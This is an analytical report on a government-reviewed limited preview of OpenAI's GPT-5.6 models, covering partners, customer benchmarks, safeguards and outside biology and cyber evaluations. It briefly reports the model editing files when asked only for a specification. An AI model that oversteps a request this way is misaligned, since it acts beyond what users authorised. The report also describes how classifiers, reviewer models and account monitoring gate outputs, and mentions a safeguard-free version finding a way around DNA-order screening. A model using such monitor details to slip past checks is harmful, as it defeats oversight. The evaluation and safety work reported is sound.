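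Several facts suggest that partners did not have to do security work. Membership in OpenAI's program for defenders did not entitle a company to early access. OpenAI's announcement listed "cyber defenders" among the people whom the process was keeping from the best tools, which would be an odd complaint if the partners were all defenders. The source who told Axios why officials had stepped in talked about the model's abilities and the need for safeguards, not about what kind of customer should have the model.

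Some of the partners may have done security work. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that approved organizations could get versions of the models with relaxed safeguards. These would be most useful to security or biology teams, because the normal safeguards are most likely to block their legitimate requests. This suggests that the group included some such teams, but not that officials required every partner to be one.

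Ordinary developers suspected that size or fame mattered. One asked in *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, how to get early access "without being a f500 [Fortune 500 company] or famous person". Another pointed to the help page, which listed an account representative as a requirement.

That requirement probably favored large customers, because companies tend to assign representatives to clients who spend a lot. But OpenAI set no minimum for revenue, staff or spending, so a small company with a representative also met the requirement. OpenAI had also given small companies such as Every and MagicPath early access to GPT-5.5. Browne lost access to the model despite having a large audience among programmers, which suggests that fame was not enough.

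The most serious suspicion was political favoritism. The Associated Press reported that Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts who co-wrote a bipartisan AI bill, complained of "appointees in Washington deciding who's in and who's out". Mowshowitz guessed that officials would not play favorites much among American companies by default, but would use access as leverage for other things.

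None of the reports describes officials turning down an American company, for political reasons or any other. This is only weak reassurance, because OpenAI chose which organizations to propose and could have left out those likely to annoy the administration. Outsiders also can't check for a pattern, since neither the list OpenAI submitted nor the list officials returned is public.

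## Which organizations can be identified

None of the roughly 20 trusted partners has been confirmed by name, and no organization seems to have said that it was one. The closest thing to a list is the 20 companies whose praise for GPT-5.6 appeared in OpenAI's post of 9 July, when the preview ended. Some of them were probably partners, but the two groups are very unlikely to be the same. A few people who had tried the model early also wrote about it on X, and at least one had lost access before the public release.

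### The count

The figure of 20 dates from before the release. NDTV's *Trump Tightens Grip On AI, Asks OpenAI To Limit GPT-5.6 Release* reports that, after Altman's staff meeting of 24 June, a person familiar with the matter told a reporter that GPT-5.6 would go to 20 partners at first. This person may or may not have heard the number from Altman. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, took the story from a syndicated feed, almost certainly Bloomberg's, because Quartz credits Bloomberg with the same details.

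On launch day, 26 June, an Axios article mentioned "around 20 companies" and later "around 20 partners at launch". It gave no source for the number, but the second mention is in a passage about what OpenAI had and had not expected from the government, so the number probably came from someone at the company.

Other outlets gave much the same figure without adding a source. On 26 June, The Next Web gave "roughly 20 partners" in its text and "just 20" in its headline. Quartz (2026) gave 20 in a second article after the launch. The count therefore comes mainly from one person who knew the plan in advance and from Axios' reporting two days later. These two sources agree, which is decent evidence for the size of the group on 26 June but weaker evidence for any later date, because OpenAI planned to add customers the following week.

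Axios called the recipients companies, Bloomberg's source called them partners, and *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, in The Batch, called them organizations. The differences probably weren't deliberate. Axios switched from "companies" to "partners" within one article, and OpenAI's own description, "a select group of trusted partners and organizations", could cover almost anything. The word "companies" therefore may not rule out universities, nonprofits or public agencies.

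It is also unclear whether the 20 include outside testers. OpenAI said on 26 June that human experts from other organizations would keep attacking the model's safeguards during the preview. In its July post, it mentioned such expert organizations alongside the trusted partners, as if they were separate groups. If the count did include them, fewer than 20 businesses had the model for their own work.

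The number of partners is a poor guide to the number of users, because a partner could be a startup with a dozen engineers or a company with tens of thousands.

### The names in public

OpenAI did not name the partners at launch, as Quartz noted the same day, and no later publication of their names has surfaced. Neither Axios nor Roytburg and Nolan named any partner in their launch-day reports.

An organization could also have named itself, but no software company, security firm, cloud provider, bank or public agency appears to have said that it was using GPT-5.6 as a trusted partner between 26 June and 8 July. This is only weak evidence that any particular organization was not a partner. A partner may have agreed to keep quiet, or may have seen little benefit in advertising its access to a model with strong hacking skills that its competitors could not get.

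The table below sorts the names linked to early use of GPT-5.6 by the strength of the evidence. An organization would count as confirmed if it said that it took part in the limited preview. If a press report identified it as a partner, it would fall in the next grade down. "Only" means that the evidence goes no further, so the company may still have been in the preview.

| Grade | Organizations | Field |
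|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by the organization as a trusted partner | None | |
| Named by the press as a trusted partner | None | |
| Launch-day customer only | Cursor, Cognition, Qodo, Lovable, Base44 | Coding tools and app builders |
| Launch-day customer only | Balyasny Asset Management, Basis, ModelML, Ramp, Rogo | Finance and accounting |
| Launch-day customer only | Canva, Figma, Notion | Design and documents |
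| Launch-day customer only | Clio, Legora | Legal software |
| Launch-day customer only | Shopify, Triple Whale | Online retail |
| Launch-day customer only | Cisco, Microsoft | Large technology companies |
| Launch-day customer only | PlayCo | Games |
| Alpha tester only | MagicPath, T3 Chat | Design software, chatbots |

The table excludes organizations that received the model to test it, such as METR and SecureBio. It also excludes the 17 organizations that OpenAI named in April as supporters of Trusted Access for Cyber, except Cisco, which is included because OpenAI quoted it in July.

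### The 20 launch-day customers

The launch-day names come from a copy of OpenAI's 9 July post kept by Tabbit, a company that makes a web browser. Tabbit dates the copy 19 August and warns that it includes machine translation. The company names should still be reliable enough, but the quotations may not match the original word for word. The copy also includes a price change from 30 July, so it is not identical to the launch-day page. OpenAI could have added or removed a customer in between, though nothing in the copy suggests that it did.

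OpenAI presented the customers in two groups. Eleven, beginning with Cursor, appear in a part of the post about coding and efficiency. The other nine, beginning with Lovable, follow OpenAI's statement that early testers saw better results in office work across many fields. OpenAI does not state the total of 20.

These companies probably all had the model before the public did, since they praised it on release day, but it is unclear how each got access. A company might have tried GPT-5.6 as an alpha tester before 26 June, joined the limited preview on its first day, or joined in the preview's second week, when OpenAI was widening access. Some may have done more than one of these.

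The two quotations that can be read in full illustrate the difficulty. Oskar Schulz, the president of Cursor, mentions strong early results on his company's own benchmark and says Cursor looks forward to bringing the model to its users. Cursor had evidently tested GPT-5.6 but not yet offered it to customers when he wrote this. It could have run those tests in May as easily as in July.

Fabian Hedin is a co-founder of Lovable, whose product builds working applications from a user's written description. He describes GPT-5.6 as one of the models Lovable currently uses and compares its performance on users' tasks with that of an earlier model. Taken literally, this means that Lovable had put GPT-5.6 into its product before the public release. A preview partner could do that if its contract with OpenAI allowed it, so Hedin's statement is a better sign of preview access than Schulz's. But Hedin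 was writing for publication on launch day, when Lovable could use the model like anyone else, and "currently" may refer only to that day.

### Why the matching number proves little

The similar totals are weak evidence that the 20 customers quoted in OpenAI's July post are the roughly 20 trusted partners from June. "Around 20" could equally mean 18 or 23 partners, and the July total combines two sets of quotations that OpenAI used to illustrate different parts of its post.

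The lists would be identical only if every partner had tried the model, liked it, and agreed to be quoted within two weeks. OpenAI would also have had to leave out every alpha tester that wasn't a partner, although alpha testers had often used the model for longer. In April, OpenAI named only a few of its early-access partners for GPT-5.5, and there is no reason to think it named every partner in July.

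The locations of the 20 launch-day customers also make it less likely that they were the first group given access. OpenAI planned to add international partners after the launch, but at least seven of these customers began outside the United States: Canva in Australia, Shopify and Clio in Canada, Lovable and Legora in Sweden, and Qodo and Base44 in Israel. Several have American offices, and officials may not have treated them all as foreign. Even so, a first group with this many companies from abroad would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's plan. These seven are more likely to have been alpha testers or to have joined later in the preview.

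OpenAI's wording is weak evidence for the same conclusion. It calls some of the quoted companies early testers. Elsewhere in the July post, it uses "trusted partners" for organizations that helped test the safeguards during the preview, and names none of them there. But OpenAI may have preferred not to remind readers of the government's part in the launch.

Comparing the 20 launch-day customers with earlier lists gives another reason for caution. They include no bank, no public agency and no company that mainly sells security products. Cisco is the only one OpenAI had named in April as a supporter of Trusted Access for Cyber, and only Cisco and Microsoft were among the 11 named launch partners of Anthropic's Project Glasswing. If officials favored organizations that defend critical infrastructure, most of the June partners are missing from the July post. If they didn't, the absence of banks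 and security firms is less surprising, but it still doesn't show who the June partners were.

Some overlap is still likely, because OpenAI needed customers who could describe real work with the finished model, and the partners were the obvious ones to ask. Cisco is perhaps the best guess. It is American, it appeared on both companies' lists of defenders in April, and officials would have easily recognized it. Cursor is also plausible, since it had tested GPT-5.5 early and could reach many programmers. Microsoft is harder to place, because it is a major investor in OpenAI and sells OpenAI's models through its cloud. It may have received GPT-5.6 under those arrangements without taking one of the 20 places.

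These are guesses based on the companies' circumstances, and they are less likely to be right if the alpha group was large. OpenAI did not say in its announcement or on its help page how many alpha testers there were. If the number was close to 200, as it was for the partners who tried GPT-5.5, a company with early experience of GPT-5.6 was much more likely to have been an alpha tester than one of the first 20 partners.

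### Theo Browne and the other early testers

OpenAI addressed former alpha testers directly on its help page, which suggests the company expected questions because enough of them had lost access to the model or soon would.

Theo Browne of T3 Chat seems to have been one of them. He wrote that "we lost access" in a post quoted by Axios, where "we" could mean his company or a wider group of testers. He gave no date, but the simplest explanation is that he lost access around 26 June, when OpenAI cut the number of users to satisfy the government, and that T3 Chat was not among the partners.

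Other explanations are possible. OpenAI may have ended the alpha test earlier for its own reasons, and Browne may have regained access to the model by the time he wrote. Under any of these explanations, T3 Chat had used GPT-5.6 and then lost access for a while before the public release. An enthusiastic early review is therefore not evidence that the reviewer was a trusted partner.

Pietro Schirano, who runs the design-software company MagicPath, is a less clear case. Axios quoted him as saying he had been testing the model "for months". The preview was then only 12 days old, so he must have started as an alpha tester. Even two months of testing would have begun in early May, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and some weeks before it began showing GPT-5.6 to officials. He may have been using an unfinished version then, or using "months" loosely.

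Schirano also wrote as if he still had the model. If his access never lapsed, either MagicPath was a trusted partner or OpenAI let some alpha testers who were not among the roughly 20 organizations keep using it. In the second case, the press count would not include everyone using GPT-5.6 during the preview. But "I've been testing it for months" is compatible with a two-week gap, so MagicPath is best classed as an alpha tester until there is firmer evidence.

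Axios also quoted Matt Shumer, an investor, who called Sol an amazing model but found Anthropic's Fable 5 "quite a bit better" on almost every task he tried. He gave no dates either. Fable 5 was available to the public from 9 June until Anthropic shut it down on 12 June, and again from 1 July. If Shumer ran the two models side by side, he did it either in those few days in June, when Sol was still in alpha testing, or in the last week or so of the preview. He could equally have tested them weeks apart. Individuals were not eligible for the preview, so an investor would have needed access through an organization in July. That makes alpha testing somewhat more likely, but the evidence is too weak to put him in the table.

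Axios noted that many of the most positive early reviews came from OpenAI's own employees. They could use the model without being alpha testers or partners, so anyone reconstructing the list from posts on X would have to exclude them.

### The Amazon Bedrock report

The Stack, a technology news site, wrote after the launch that Bloomberg had reported 20 partners receiving access through Amazon's Bedrock. Bedrock is a cloud service that lets companies use AI models from several developers through their existing Amazon accounts. If The Stack's wording is accurate, every partner was an Amazon cloud customer, which would considerably narrow the field of possible partners.

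The original report made a weaker claim. In the syndicated story on NDTV, the unnamed source, describing the plan before the release, said that "a path" to GPT-5.6 would be through Bedrock, which left room for other ways to get access. Quartz kept this sense when it called Bedrock "one route in". NDTV's own summary at the top of the page changed the plan to access "for 20 partners via Amazon's Bedrock platform", much as The Stack's version did. Someone reading quickly could easily connect the number of partners with the name of the platform.

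The Next Web reported on 26 June that Sol was "also available" through Bedrock, but gave no source. This may be independent confirmation, or it may be Bloomberg's forecast rewritten in the present tense.

OpenAI, by contrast, mentioned only its API and Codex. There are at least three ways to reconcile this with Bloomberg's story:

- OpenAI dropped Bedrock from the plan between Wednesday's staff meeting and Friday's launch.
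- A few partners used Bedrock, and OpenAI described only the products it runs itself.
- The source was thinking of the wider release, when Bedrock did become a way to reach the models.

Access through Bedrock is less likely because OpenAI tied each approval to particular OpenAI accounts, while Bedrock customers sign in with Amazon credentials. The mention of Codex in OpenAI's description doesn't rule out Bedrock, however, because Amazon had offered a version of Codex there since April.

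Amazon's dated log of OpenAI models on Bedrock has no entry for a June preview, and GPT-5.6 first appears there on 9 July as generally available (Amazon, 2026). The log does include other restricted releases, with a limited preview of OpenAI's models in April and two security offerings for eligible customers only in August. The lack of a June entry is therefore weak evidence against the Bedrock report, since Amazon might well have chosen not to advertise a two-week arrangement for customers whose names the government was reviewing.

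Amazon's log lists all three GPT-5.6 models on Bedrock on 9 July, the day of the public release, but AWS's technical documentation, *GPT-5.6 Sol*, gives Sol's launch date as 13 July. The later date may reflect a gradual rollout or a delay in the documentation. Both dates fall after the preview, so neither supports the claim that partners were using Bedrock in June.

The evidence suggests at most that OpenAI planned to offer Bedrock as one way to access the model. It is unconfirmed whether any partner used it, and Bloomberg's story gives no reason to think that all of them did. A company that keeps its software on another cloud could therefore still be a partner.

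The report also doesn't put Amazon itself among the 20. Amazon could have prepared Bedrock to host GPT-5.6 for others without being a trusted partner. In August, a month after the public release, Amazon wrote that its security teams were already using two OpenAI offerings, one of them based on Sol, to find and fix vulnerabilities. That doesn't show whether Amazon had the model in June.

Cerebras, which makes unusually large AI chips, is in a similar position. On 26 June, OpenAI said it would launch Sol on Cerebras hardware in July, at up to 750 tokens per second. Cerebras probably needed some form of access to prepare, but as a supplier. OpenAI said it would at first offer the faster service only to "select customers" because capacity was limited. Some of those customers might also have been trusted partners, but OpenAI did not say whether they were.

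## What customers used the model for

OpenAI wanted to learn from the limited preview whether GPT-5.6's new safeguards stopped misuse and still let people do legitimate work. In its June announcement, it wrote that feedback from partners would help it reduce unnecessary blocks and delays before the wider release.

Customers later wrote mostly about using GPT-5.6 to write and review code, build apps, make presentations, and do financial and legal research, and about how it compared with other models. They wrote almost nothing about the safeguards. Few of them dated their tests, so it is hard to tell which results came from the preview and which came from alpha testing before 26 June.

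### The safeguards partners encountered

According to OpenAI's preview system card, users could ask for help with debugging, security training, and human-directed searches for flaws in code. They could not ask for advanced malware to release indiscriminately, or have the model find flaws in other people's live systems on its own and combine them into an attack. OpenAI trained the models to refuse prohibited requests, even disguised ones.

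A disguised request could still get past this training, so OpenAI also checked answers as the model wrote them. For higher-risk uses of Sol and Terra, it introduced activation classifiers, which monitor a model's internal activity for patterns that tend to come before harmful output. When a classifier detected one, the answer stopped appearing while a larger reasoning model reviewed the conversation. OpenAI withheld the rest of the answer unless the reviewing model found no harm.

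A simpler check ran on every conversation with the three models. A fast classifier picked out messages about biology or hacking, and the reasoning model then blocked any answer in OpenAI's high-risk categories.

Repeated flags could lead to a review of the whole account, usually by software but sometimes by a person. OpenAI might then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, or suspend it. A partner that had built Sol into its own product could label each request with a code for the end user who sent it. That let OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the partner's other users.

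According to an OpenAI help page written before GPT-5.6 reached ChatGPT, Codex displayed a notice that a request "requires additional safety checks" and offered to retry it with Luna, a faster, less capable model without this check. Codex switched models only if the user chose to. If the answer failed the check, the user saw "This content can't be shown". API requests under review could take longer.

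If an account sent many requests that looked risky, OpenAI could temporarily check everything that account sent to Sol or Terra. A programmer who had been studying malware might then wait longer for help with an unrelated task, such as renaming variables.

Before the preview, OpenAI tested its monitoring system on deliberately difficult examples. The system caught 94.8 percent of the biology cases and 81.6 percent of the hacking cases. In a second test, OpenAI found that Sol avoided needless refusals on 98.9 percent of harmless questions about advanced biology, up from 91.7 percent for GPT-5.5. But that test covered only the model's own refusals, without the classifiers or the review. OpenAI needed customers to use the complete system to find out how often it interrupted legitimate work.

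### Twenty quotations without dates

Most of the customer results come from the 20 quotations in OpenAI's post of 9 July. EWM's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 with better performance and reduced costs*, an article on a Swiss website, reproduces all of them but doesn't name the source of two. By elimination, those two are from Balyasny Asset Management and Triple Whale. One is about financial research and the other is about interfaces for online shops, which fits those companies.

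OpenAI selected the quotations to promote a product. The companies ran their own tests, often on their own benchmarks. When they named another model, it was usually OpenAI's GPT-5.5. None mentioned a blocked request.

None gave a test date either, and alpha access began by late May. The investor Matt Shumer (2026) wrote in *My GPT-5.6 Review* that he got the model on 27 May. The staff of Every used Sol for about a month and lost access at the end of June, when the model "went through government review", so Every was an alpha tester and apparently not one of the first trusted partners. Unless a specific clue shows otherwise, each result below could come from either the alpha or the trusted-partner period.

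A comparison with Anthropic's Fable 5 gives a clue to its date, because the public could use that model only briefly in June and then again from 1 July. The GPT-5.6 results in the comparison could still be older.

### Coding and code review

Cursor tested GPT-5.6 on CursorBench, its own benchmark for coding models, and Cursor's president called the model one of the strongest the company had tested on it. When Cursor offered the model to its users at the general release, it reported that Sol scored 67.2 percent on CursorBench 3.2 at the "Max" effort setting. The announcement included no scores for other models, so it doesn't show how large the improvement was.

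Qodo, which sells code review software, compared GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.5. Its chief executive, Itamar Friedman, said in OpenAI's post that GPT-5.6 had the better F1 score, a combined measure of accuracy. He said it also used about a third as many tokens on each pull request (a proposed change to a program), and its median time was half as long.

Qodo's own post about GPT-5.6 compared how well it and GPT-5.5 found defects that the company had planted in real code changes from open-source projects. Precision, the share of reported problems that were real, rose from 0.80 with GPT-5.5 to 0.82 with GPT-5.6. Recall, the share of real problems that the model found, fell from 0.610 to 0.590. These figures give an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of about 0.692 for GPT-5.5 and 0.686 for GPT-5.6. Qodo treated the changes in recall and F1 as normal variation. GPT-5.6 used about half as many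 tokens as GPT-5.5 and finished 1.5 times faster.

On these figures, GPT-5.6 did not beat GPT-5.5 on F1, and its savings were smaller than Friedman said. He was referring to several internal and external benchmarks, so he may have meant other tests or an earlier version of the model. In both accounts, GPT-5.6 used fewer tokens and took less time.

CodeRabbit, another code-review company, found more defects with Sol but also got more false alarms, whereas Qodo had found about as many defects as before with fewer false alarms. OpenAI did not quote CodeRabbit in July. *GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra* (Flores and Vijay, 2026) reports that CodeRabbit added Sol to the group of models it already used. Sol found 69 of 99 known problems, and adding it raised the success rate by 7.4 percentage points. But only 31.6 percent of its actionable comments were correct enough to keep, 8.2 points below the existing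 group. The companies used different tests and baselines, so neither result shows how Sol would do in another company's review software.

CodeRabbit also gave Sol and Terra more than 100 long programming tasks in five languages. Sol completed 63.7 percent and Terra 40.7 percent. Terra's tokens cost half as much as Sol's, but it used 55,594 output tokens per task, compared with 20,968 for Sol. At list prices, output tokens alone cost about 83 cents per attempt for Terra and 63 cents for Sol, or about $2.05 and 99 cents per completed task.

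Flores and Vijay published these results on release day and mentioned Codex runs lasting several days, so CodeRabbit almost certainly had the model before then. They did not say when CodeRabbit's access began.

Other customers described their programming work without measuring it. A Shopify engineer used Codex to research a change, plan it and then write it in stages. He found that GPT-5.6 followed his intentions better than GPT-5.5 and linked more reliably to the relevant lines of code. An engineer at the finance company Ramp had the model inspect live systems, find bugs, change the code and check the result. Cognition praised the model's performance and cost in coding agents but gave no figures.

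### Building apps

Lovable reported that GPT-5.6 built apps with about 25 percent fewer steps and 35 to 48 percent fewer tool calls than "the prior model", which it did not name. A tool call is a request the model makes to other software, for example to read a file or run a test.

Lovable also reported 15 percent fewer stuck runs. If this is a relative reduction, a rate of 20 stuck runs per 100 would fall to about 17. The company said more projects succeeded but gave no number. These results are somewhat more likely to have come from the preview than from alpha testing.

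Base44, a competitor of Lovable, tested GPT-5.6 on 30 real app-building conversations and found that it used 22 percent fewer input tokens and 23 percent fewer output tokens than GPT-5.5. Base44 called the model "competitive" on new projects and long conversations but saw a clearer improvement in design. In a test of seven interface-building tasks, described in a quotation that is probably Triple Whale's, GPT-5.6 scored 4.4 out of 5, GPT-5.5 scored 4.0, and "Claude 4.8", presumably Anthropic's Opus 4.8, scored 3.5.

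The game company PlayCo measured the largest saving, but it compared two ways of using GPT-5.6 rather than GPT-5.6 with an older model. Normally, a model calls a tool, reads the full result and decides what to do next. With a new feature called Programmatic Tool Calling, it writes a short program that calls several tools, filters their results and returns only what the model needs. PlayCo used this to build 3D scenes in the Unity game engine. Compared with calling the tools directly, GPT-5.6 used 63.5 percent fewer tokens and half as many turns, and the scenes looked about as good.

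### Office and financial work

Every gave the most detailed account of office work. Its head of operations asked Sol, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 to find an email, combine data from 46 attached files with an existing spreadsheet, and analyze the result. Sol found the email, identified missing information and asked seven questions, each with a recommended answer. It then produced a usable first draft. GPT-5.5 asked where the email was, though she had named the sender, and its first attempt was unusable. Fable 5 suggested a useful summary sheet but asked her to move the files to Google Drive first.

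Later, the same employee caught Sol making a serious calculation error in an analysis of ChatGPT usage. Every's staff also used the model to manage email, track decisions from meetings, and turn marketing ideas into emails and web pages. They probably did most of this during alpha testing, because Every lost access around the start of the preview. The comparison with Fable 5 must have come after that model's release on 9 June, unless Every had early access to it.

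OpenAI's launch-day customers gave more numbers and less detail:

| Customer | Task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogo | Financial research | GPT-5.5 | Accuracy up 3.6 points, quality score up 6.2 points |
| Balyasny (by elimination) | Financial research | Not named | 1.72 times as token-efficient; 88 percent on questions needing several steps |
| Model ML | Presentations for 20 client workflows | Fable 5 | 39 percent fewer tokens per presentation |
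| Canva | Slides | Unnamed competing models | About 1.6 times as token-efficient |
| Notion | Automated workplace agents | GPT-5.5, replaced with Terra | Many agents did as well, at half the cost and with 16 percent fewer tokens |

Each company measured its own result. Rogo also tried Programmatic Tool Calling, which used 24 percent fewer output tokens and finished 28 percent faster with the same quality. Model ML's comparison has the clearest link to the preview because it involved hundreds of presentations, which is a lot to make in the four days Fable 5 was available in June.

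Customers reported larger gains in efficiency than in quality. Terra is half the price of both Sol and GPT-5.5, so Sol apparently costs the same per token as GPT-5.5. An office that needs a quarter fewer tokens with Sol would therefore pay about a quarter less.

Microsoft and Basis described their results without numbers. Microsoft said the documents GPT-5.6 produced in its 365 office software needed less correction. Basis, which makes accounting software, liked the way Sol divided complex accounting work among subagents.

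### Legal work

Clio, which makes software for law firms, tested GPT-5.6 on legal research and transactional work. It reported better quality with 14 percent fewer tokens but did not name the model it used for comparison. In multi-step document analysis, Programmatic Tool Calling cut the tokens sent to the model by 38 percent with no loss of quality.

Legora's results were more mixed. In its own tests, GPT-5.6 "improved or held steady in 5 of 7 tasks", which implies that it did worse on the other two. No other customer among the 20 came as close to reporting a loss. Legora saw the largest gains in drafting structured documents and reviewing precedents. It, too, did not name the model it compared GPT-5.6 with.

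### Security work

None of the 20 quoted customers described security work, although hacking was the government's main concern about the model. Even Cisco, which sells security products, praised GPT-5.6 for clear research reports and diagrams. Security teams may have preferred not to discuss flaws before fixing them, or OpenAI may have left their comments out. The quotations are therefore poor evidence of how much security work partners did.

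Shumer has Fable 5 write code and GPT-5.6 audit it for security problems, and he suggests running such an audit automatically after every change. He found GPT-5.6 good at the work and more willing to do it than Fable 5, which could refuse harmless tasks that looked dangerous. This is one person's experience, and he gives no count of the flaws found or the requests blocked. He wrote on 8 July that this was his workflow "now", so he seems to have still had access to GPT-5.6, or regained it, by the day before the public release.

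### Testers who preferred Fable 5

Shumer was at first more enthusiastic than most of the customers OpenAI quoted. He had GPT-5.6 build an explorable 3D Manhattan, with a subway running on the real timetable, using a Codex feature that keeps the model working until it meets a stated goal. Another project, a game in which buildings collapse realistically, ran for five days and went through more than 70 versions. He did this kind of work in the two weeks after 27 May, so it was part of alpha testing.

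Then Anthropic released Fable 5, and he stopped using GPT-5.6 "almost immediately". He repeated some of the projects and found that Fable produced dramatically better 3D work with much less guidance. He still recommended GPT-5.6 for conventional programming, where Fable was slower and more expensive.

He also complained that GPT-5.6 had started editing files when he had only asked for a written specification. OpenAI had seen the same tendency in its own tests of coding agents, where GPT-5.6 went beyond what the user wanted more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely.

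Every found a similar gap on its Senior Engineer benchmark, in which a model must rewrite a messy program as an experienced engineer would. Sol scored 56 out of 100 and Fable 5 scored 90. Sol understood the program but added about 12,900 lines of code, and most of the score difference came from the parts of the test that reward simplicity. Sol also came last of six models on Every's writing test.

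Every's staff preferred Sol for most daily work, including writing, because it was fast and responded well to correction. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) quoted Every's chief executive, Dan Shipper, advising people to use Fable "to get across the galaxy" and GPT-5.6 "to get around town". Every disclosed that OpenAI gave it early access but had no input on the review.

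The programmer Simon Willison, who also had early access, called Sol "very competent" but had not found it better than Fable at complex coding. These reviewers chose what to publish, so they are a useful check on OpenAI's selection, but they depended on OpenAI for access and are too few to show what a typical customer thought.

### What changed for users by 9 July

In its post on the general release, OpenAI said trusted partners and expert organizations had helped test the defenses and strengthen the safeguards during the preview. It gave no example of a change based on a partner's feedback. Nor did it report how often the safeguards had interrupted legitimate work, which was one of the main things it wanted to learn from the preview.

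The safeguards may have become stricter in those two weeks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the July update of the preview card, says the company was taking "a more conservative approach" and that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. The summary at the start of the June card included neither statement.

OpenAI did not say whether it had tightened the safeguards or was only now disclosing how strict they already were. The monitoring system caught 80.6 percent of hacking cases in OpenAI's difficult test set in July, almost the same as in June, which is slight evidence that the safeguards had not changed. "Potentially harmful" activity can also include legitimate security work, so the tenfold increase in blocking does not show how many more attacks were prevented.

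OpenAI acknowledged that these measures could interfere with harmless use and pointed to an option in ChatGPT and Codex to retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. Codex already had a retry button during the preview, so the option was new mainly for people using GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT. A later version of OpenAI's help page *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* no longer mentions the button, though OpenAI may have kept it.

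The account-wide checks now extended to ChatGPT, so risky-looking requests in Codex could slow down the same person's ChatGPT conversations, and vice versa.

From 9 July, security professionals in Trusted Access for Cyber could use GPT-5.6 with safeguards adjusted to reduce interruptions to defensive work such as analyzing malware and testing patches.

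## Government and outside evaluators with access

Besides the roughly 20 trusted partners, a group of outside evaluators had access to GPT-5.6 Sol before the general release. They measured how dangerous the model's abilities were or tried to get past its safeguards. The group included government bodies in the United States and Britain, nonprofits and private security firms.

Testing Sol does not by itself show that an evaluator was one of the roughly 20 partners. Several evaluators had done their main tests before the preview began on 26 June. Some also used versions of Sol without its usual safety measures, and OpenAI never said the partners had this kind of access. An organization could still have been both a tester and a partner.

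### CAISI's tests

On 7 July, two days before the general release, Axios reported that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, had done additional testing on GPT-5.6. It also reported that OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions. Both details come from one unnamed source. Quartz (2026) repeated them on 9 July but credited earlier reporting, so its article is not independent confirmation.

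The word "additional" suggests that officials had already examined the model in some way. Axios had reported on 25 June that the White House had been able to preview the model's abilities, which could mean anything from watching a demonstration to running tests. Neither Axios article gives dates for CAISI's work. If CAISI did most of that work during the preview, it had less than two weeks.

The main first-hand account comes from Sam Altman, who told CNBC on 9 July that people in government were "doing good work testing and red teaming these models". Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Debuts New Model Following Input From US Government*, Altman said the government ran tests and raised problems for OpenAI to address. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) is based on the same interview.

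It is unclear what those changes were or whether any came from CAISI's results. Quartz wrote that Sol's abilities in coding, biology and cybersecurity had drawn federal scrutiny, but did not say that CAISI had tested all three. Altman also had reason to be generous, because he had just obtained the wide release he wanted, and he told CNBC that OpenAI would soon begin the process again with its next model.

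CAISI's reports on other models give some idea of what it can test. Its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, compared the model's overall abilities with those of American models. CAISI also checked whether the safeguards stopped the model from helping to build cyberattacks or answering sensitive biology questions, and how well the model resisted jailbreaks and attempts to hijack it when it worked as an agent. CAISI may have run similar tests on GPT-5.6, but it does not appear to have published a report on them.

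OpenAI didn't publish the results either. Neither of its system cards for GPT-5.6 has a section on CAISI, although its April card for GPT-5.5 has one on CAISI's biology evaluation. The government may have wanted to keep the new results confidential, since Trump's 2 June order planned a classified process for cyber testing. Without the results, outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI found a problem that the other evaluators missed.

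### SecureBio's biology tests

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* is about whether Sol could help someone misuse biology. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested several pre-release versions, including one that OpenAI said was representative of the launch model. For these tests OpenAI turned off the filters that normally block hazardous biology questions. SecureBio also had a "railfree" version, which lacked the filters and had not learned to refuse requests. Testers can use such a version to measure what a model can do, including things OpenAI would not let customers do with it.

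SecureBio used four benchmarks of expert knowledge. The launch candidate scored higher than any model SecureBio had tested before on three of them, and higher than any human expert on all four. OpenAI gives the best scores from either the normal or the railfree version in its system card:

| Benchmark | Best GPT-5.6 Sol score |
|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 53.5% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 60.0% |
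| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 68.4% |
| World-Class Bio | 68.3% |

The largest gain over GPT-5.5 was on World-Class Bio, where the older model scored 59.7 percent. The test's questions cover niche topics that only a handful of specialists worldwide know well, and the model has to write its own answers instead of choosing from a list.

SecureBio also tested whether the model could carry out longer tasks, beyond answering questions. In ReproBAIT, an AI agent reads a scientific paper about a biological AI tool and tries to rebuild the tool. The railfree version of Sol scored 85 percent, and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, scored 82 percent. The launch candidate recovered 82 percent of the original tools' published performance on average, so the model customers received was apparently no better at this than GPT-5.5.

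In a protein-design test, the launch candidate did better than any other model on every task it attempted, but it refused the highest-level planning steps. Another test measured whether a model could get around the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. The railfree version set a new record by finding a known method that would be inconvenient in practice, while the launch candidate refused the task.

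SecureBio's scientists also worked with the railfree version directly. It could plan and carry out a long scientific task while coordinating several subagents, but it still needed human input because its judgment was limited. SecureBio concluded that GPT-5.6 could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience. Because the tested version had its protections removed, this conclusion doesn't show how much help an ordinary user could get.

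After the limited release, SecureBio tested how well Sol's biology safeguards separated dangerous requests from harmless ones. Sol answered 99 percent of the safe prompts correctly but refused only 66 percent of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90 percent. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring system caught 94.8 percent of difficult biology cases. The two tests used different prompts, and SecureBio may class some questions as high-risk that OpenAI chooses to allow. SecureBio's result was still much less reassuring than OpenAI's, and OpenAI did not include it in the SecureBio section of its July card.

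SecureBio probably ran this test before 9 July, since its report describes Sol as available only to a limited set of organizations. It may therefore have had access during the preview, but it used that access to test the model, and nothing in the report suggests that it was a trusted partner. An evaluator's access can also be very short, as when SecureBio had the pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 for eight days in April.

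### METR and the time horizon

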